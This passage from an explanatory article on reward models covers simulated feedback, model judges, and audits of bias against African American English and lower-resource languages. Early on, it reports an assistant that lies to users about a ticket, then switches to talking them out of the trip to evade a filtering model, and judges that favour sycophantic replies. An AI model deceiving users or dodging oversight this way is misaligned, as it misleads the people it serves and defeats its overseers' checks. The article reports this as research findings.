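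In the Bradley–Terry example, one annotator in ten was outvoted because the reward model couldn't distinguish between the groups. Here the assistant could, so ratings from just one user in fifty were enough to change how it treated those users. More information about a user therefore helps only if the user's ratings reliably reflect what is good for them.

The researchers designed the simulated users to give exploitable feedback, so the results don't show how often real people would give it. The 2% were also meant to be gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and people with low literacy or little knowledge of a subject aren't necessarily either. They are more like the users in the booking case, who had no weakness of character and rewarded a lie only because they couldn't check it.

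### Feedback from other models

A developer can also write down a principle, have a model choose which of two responses follows it better, and train on those choices. Anthropic introduced a method of this kind, called constitutional AI, in 2022. In theory, it could solve the problem of being outvoted. A developer who wanted plain answers for people who need them could write that as a rule and have the model apply it to every comparison, without recruiting annotators.

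Models are fairly good at applying a definition when they have one. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, GPT-4o received detailed definitions of the values in question and picked the response that fitted better in 80% to 91% of cases. They are much worse at standing in for a particular person. For PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's profile and the participant's four actual conversations, then asked it to rank them. It picked the person's favourite 40% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. When it held its own conversations in the role of the participant, the figure fell to 32%. (People's own ratings and rankings agreed on the favourite 69% of the time.)

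GPT-4o's average ranking of the four models was nevertheless almost the same as people's. A developer who checked only the average would therefore think the simulation was excellent, even though it missed most of the differences between individuals. GPT-4o also favored long and sycophantic replies, much as the participants did. Replacing people with a model that simulates them therefore keeps the pooling problem and some of the bias.

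Using a model to check users' ratings has mixed results too. Williams and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This often reduced the harm, but in the booking setting the assistant switched from lying about the ticket to talking users out of the trip, which was harder for GPT-4o-mini to detect. For instance, it asked whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

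Feedback from models is most promising where someone can state the standard clearly, and least promising where a model has to guess what a person would like. The standard "use plain language" falls between these cases. A model judging answers can count long words, but because it understands every answer it reads, it can't tell from its own reading whether someone else would be lost.

Developers could check this directly with fairly few people. They could give answers to adults who read with difficulty, ask each person what they would do next, and see whether the judging model had predicted which answers worked. For an answer to the vomiting patient, they would check whether the person listening would now call for help. Participants wouldn't have to judge medical advice or write an explanation in English.

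## Audits of reward models: which ways of writing they favour

If annotators dislike a way of writing, their choices shape the reward model's scores, and those scores shape how well the assistant helps people who write that way. Companies say little about their annotators, so outsiders can rarely study these choices. The scores are easier to study because anyone with a copy of a reward model can enter a request and a response and see the result.

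In most audits, a researcher gives the reward model two texts with the same meaning in different dialects or languages and compares the scores. A researcher can also have the model score the possible answers to a survey question, then compare the highest-scoring answers with those that different groups of people gave.

### Better and worse answers in African American English

For *Rejected Dialects*, Mire and colleagues tested 17 open reward models on African American Vernacular English (AAVE). They used RewardBench, a standard test of whether a reward model gives the higher score to the better of two responses to a request. After removing the programming tasks, they used software to translate the other 1,843 requests and their responses into AAVE. The software applied rules for grammar, such as dropping "is" from some sentences, and for spelling words as speakers pronounce them.

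The reward models were correct about 78% of the time on the original texts and 74% on the AAVE translations. All 17 did worse in AAVE, 12 of them significantly, and the largest drop was 7 points. When one prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, the reward model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English but scored the reply "1234" higher in AAVE.

"Right" here means agreeing with the choice recorded for the original English. Nobody asked AAVE speakers which of the translated responses they preferred. The translations may also sound unnatural. In an earlier check of the spelling rules, linguistics students who speak AAVE rated translated social media posts 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural.

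A second comparison suggests that some of the penalty may have been for clumsy translation. When Mire and colleagues compared each response with its own translation, all 17 reward models scored the mainstream version higher. But on 2,365 pairs that people had written, mostly tweets in AAVE with a mainstream rewrite, six models scored the mainstream versions higher, nine scored the AAVE versions higher, and two showed no clear difference. Tweets are not much like an assistant's answers, so this is not a clean test either.

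### Steering replies towards mainstream English

Mire and colleagues also tested whether reward models penalised replies in AAVE less when the request was in AAVE too, and found little difference. All 17 models scored the mainstream English reply higher, by 0.34 to 0.85 standard deviations, compared with 0.39 to 0.96 when the request was in mainstream English. Training an assistant on these scores would reward it for answering everyone in mainstream English.

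Many AAVE speakers may want replies in standard English. Mire and colleagues cite a study by Finch and colleagues (2025), in which AAVE speakers rated a chatbot that used AAVE as less trustworthy and less suited to its role than one that used standard English. Reward models' preference for mainstream replies does more harm when the user will send the text under their own name. For example, someone who asks for help with a message to a cousin probably doesn't want it to sound formal.

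### A gap that changes direction

In *The Dialect Tax*, Yang found no uniform penalty for AAVE. Yang tested ten newer open reward models on 1,200 reasoning problems, each written in both standard English and AAVE. The correct answer was the same in both versions, so any difference in the answer's score came from the dialect of the question.

Eight of the ten reward models gave significantly different scores, with five scoring the answer higher after the standard English question and three after the AAVE one. The average score across the reward models was 0.43 points higher with standard English for programming problems, but 0.08 points higher with AAVE for logic and 0.14 for planning, with no clear difference for mathematics. All these gaps are small, at most a quarter of a standard deviation.

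The dialect a reward model favoured also depended on how its base model had been trained. The research institute Ai2 built one reward model on a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had only been pretrained, and another on a version that had also been instruction-tuned. The first favoured standard English by 0.41 points, while the second favoured AAVE by 0.19 points.

Yang also had the reward models score single words as answers to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Words and fragments found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher on average than those found only in the standard English texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". The test reveals little about real conversations, because the question is unusual and words like "regardless" are poor answers to it in any dialect. Still, the result makes it unlikely that these reward models score dialect words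 lower wherever they appear.

### How both results can hold

The two studies differ in their reward models, their tasks and their sources of AAVE, since people rather than software wrote Yang's AAVE problems. They also measured different things. Mire and colleagues checked which of two responses scored higher, while Yang checked whether the score of a single answer moved. Some invented scores show how these can come apart:

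| Request | Good answer | Poor answer |
|---|---|---|
| Standard English, either reward model | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| AAVE, reward model A | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| AAVE, reward model B | 2.0 | 2.2 |

With reward model A, AAVE lowers the scores of both the good and the poor answer by 0.4, which Yang's method would detect. But the good answer still scores 0.5 higher, so under the Bradley–Terry formula, A still predicts that people will choose it 62% of the time. With reward model B, the good answer's score does not change, so Yang's method would detect nothing, even though the poor answer now scores higher.

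Reward model B would do more damage in training. Many training methods compare the scores of several responses to the same request, so a shift that affects all of them equally cancels out. The gaps Yang found may therefore have little effect on an assistant unless the developer compares scores across requests.

The two kinds of fault also need different fixes. If a reward model ranks answers wrongly in AAVE, it probably needs training on comparisons in AAVE. Mire and colleagues found little AAVE in existing preference data, which could partly explain the drop in accuracy. They warn that more data would not remove biases from pretraining, and they want AAVE speakers to help decide how assistants handle the dialect.

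Yang's results suggest that adding a constant to every AAVE score would not remove the gap with standard English, because the gap differs between tasks. Averaged over the four tasks, standard English scores about 0.06 points higher. Adding 0.06 to the AAVE scores would leave most of the gap on programming problems. On planning problems, where AAVE already scores higher, it would widen the gap from 0.14 to 0.20.

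### The same answers in other languages

The first language audits checked rankings. In *M-RewardBench*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) translated about 2,870 of RewardBench's comparisons into more than 20 languages with Google Translate, then had people check the translations. General-purpose models acting as judges did about 3% worse on average in these languages than in English, while specialised reward models did over 8% worse. One specialised reward model was right 79.8% of the time in Spanish and 64.0% in Hebrew.

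Newer judges do better overall but are still somewhat less accurate on multilingual tests than on English ones. Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) report in *mR3* that Qwen3-8B was right 88.8% of the time on the English test and 86.6% on the multilingual one, while the smaller Qwen3-4B scored 88.0% and 84.5%. The researchers also trained their own judges on examples in 72 languages. Twenty people compared different judges' explanations for their scores in 12 languages and often preferred those from the newly trained judges, even in languages missing from the training data.

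Scores can shift a lot between languages even when accuracy is high. Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026), in *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, gave eight reward models and judges the same requests and responses in 23 languages. Languages with less text on the web tended to get higher scores. Hindi and Hebrew were near the top, while English, French and Italian were near the bottom.

These shifts matter when a developer uses one cut-off score for every language, for example to block harmful replies. With a cut-off that half of all responses would pass, the share of responses accepted differed between languages by up to 43 percentage points. One request was to explain why free speech leads to hate speech. In both English and Ukrainian, a reward model correctly ranked a response that challenged this premise above one that accepted it. But the worse response scored −4.51 in English, below the cut-off,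 and +3.57 in Ukrainian, above it. Because Ukrainian responses score higher, the filter lets more bad answers through to Ukrainian speakers.

A constant correction works better here than it would for AAVE, because each language's scores tend to shift in a consistent direction. Adjusting for each language's average reduced the differences in acceptance by 60.9%. But this requires software to identify the language, and people often mix languages. When Zhou, Resck and colleagues put Hindi content inside an English frame, the software labelled 44% of the messages as English. With the more lenient English cut-off, 75% of these mixed messages passed instead of 50%.

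The audits also leave out the languages with the least data. According to *Lost in Translation: Do LVLM Judges Generalize Across Languages?* (2026), none of the languages in M-RewardBench counts as low-resource. *Relic* (2025) reports that nearly all open reward models were trained on preference data in high-resource languages. Many Indian languages have too little preference data for retraining, so the paper proposes showing the reward model a few examples along with the text to score.

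### Whose opinions score well

A reward model that handles every dialect equally well could still favour some people's views. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared the preferences of seven open reward models with people's answers in American opinion surveys and in the PRISM study. (Elle is the same researcher as Yang.) Each model scored every possible answer to each survey question. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how closely they matched each group's answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

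The closeness of the match depended mainly on the reward model, and ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across all PRISM participants. But most of the reward models matched the same groups better than others. In the American surveys, they matched people from the South with less formal education most closely, and people with incomes under $30,000 relatively well. They did worse for some religious groups and for people with more extreme political views.

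This is surprising if most annotators are graduates, but the method may partly explain it. If a reward model has no preference between two answers, the formula gives each 50%. The model would then score 1, a perfect match, for an evenly divided group, but only 0.7 for a group that splits 80 to 20. A reward model with weak preferences would therefore seem to share the opinions of whichever group is most evenly divided. Agreement on opinions also doesn't show whether the group can read the answers.

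Elle tried to improve the match between reward models and a group by adding to the prompt a short description of a group member, an instruction to answer as one, or a question and answer about the member's background. The effects were tiny, and the reward models mostly matched a group better without these additions.

Elle did not test why prompting failed. One likely reason is that most preference data doesn't record who made each choice, so the reward model had little chance to learn how a description of a person should change the scores. The description may also shift all the answers' scores together, which would leave the percentages unchanged. The reward models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones that follow instructions better might respond differently.

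### From the score to the assistant

A reward model's bias does not always reach the assistant trained with it. In *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, Ryan, Held and Diyi Yang (2024) had the Starling reward model score countries as answers to questions such as which has the best flag. Its ranking closely followed how favourably Americans rated the same countries in opinion polls. But the assistant's ranking had little in common with the reward model's and stayed close to that of the model it was built from. The researchers think few such questions came up in training, so the reward model had little effect on how the assistant answered them.

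The same could happen with dialect. An assistant that never writes in AAVE during training can't learn from the low scores such replies would get. If few training requests are in AAVE, the reward model's mistakes on them will also have little effect, and the assistant would get little practice at answering AAVE speakers.

Ryan and colleagues tested the effect of dialect more directly by having models read transcripts of a game, in which one player gives hints and another guesses a secret word, and guess the word themselves. Before instruction tuning, accuracy was about 5% to 8% for American, Indian and Nigerian English. Instruction tuning raised one model's accuracy by 29.3 points for American English, 20.3 for Nigerian English and 15.2 for Indian English. Across all the models, the gap between dialects grew from about 1 point to as much as 17.1.

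Preference learning, the next stage, changed much less, so most of the gap in these models appeared before a reward model was involved. Instruction tuning may not have created all of it, though, because a gap is hard to see when a model guesses wrong more than nine times in ten.

The languages in the instruction-tuning examples mattered too. About 13% of the examples for the Tülu 2 model were not in English, and after training, its reading comprehension was better in all nine languages tested. But only 71 examples were in Bengali, and the model's Bengali accuracy fell by 8.2 points on a second test, which involved finding answers in a passage.

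An imperfect reward model can still be useful. *CroCo* (2026) used a reward model trained on English to rank a small assistant's own answers in other languages, then trained the assistant on those rankings. A judging model preferred the trained assistant's answers to the original's in Irish, Welsh, Maltese and Galician. This result makes sense if the reward model ranks answers within each language fairly well, even if its scores differ between languages. However, no speakers of these languages rated the answers.

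The experiment also suggests that how a developer uses the scores matters. In a small test in Danish, training on a fixed set of ranked answers helped slightly, but scoring new answers throughout training did not. The researchers suspect that continuous scoring amplifies the reward model's biases, though they tried it with only one method and only in Danish.

### From the assistant to the person

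Researchers have measured how reward models score AAVE and, separately, how well AAVE speakers fare with an assistant. In the shopping study by Seshadri and colleagues, for example, AAVE speakers succeeded less often than speakers of Standard American English. Nobody has shown that the scores contributed to that difference. It is also unclear whether the scores reflect annotators' dislike of the dialect or just how rarely it appears in the data.

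Most of the evidence comes from open reward models, because the companies behind the most popular assistants do not release theirs. Researchers have audited some closed models, such as GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4.1-mini, by asking them to judge answers. But a chatbot may judge answers quite differently from the reward model that helped train it.

A company could investigate the whole chain itself by training two assistants from the same starting point, one with its usual reward model and one with a reward model that had also learned from AAVE speakers' choices. AAVE speakers would then bring their own requests to both, without knowing which was which. If they got no better help from the second assistant, the company would have good reason to look at its instruction-tuning examples next.
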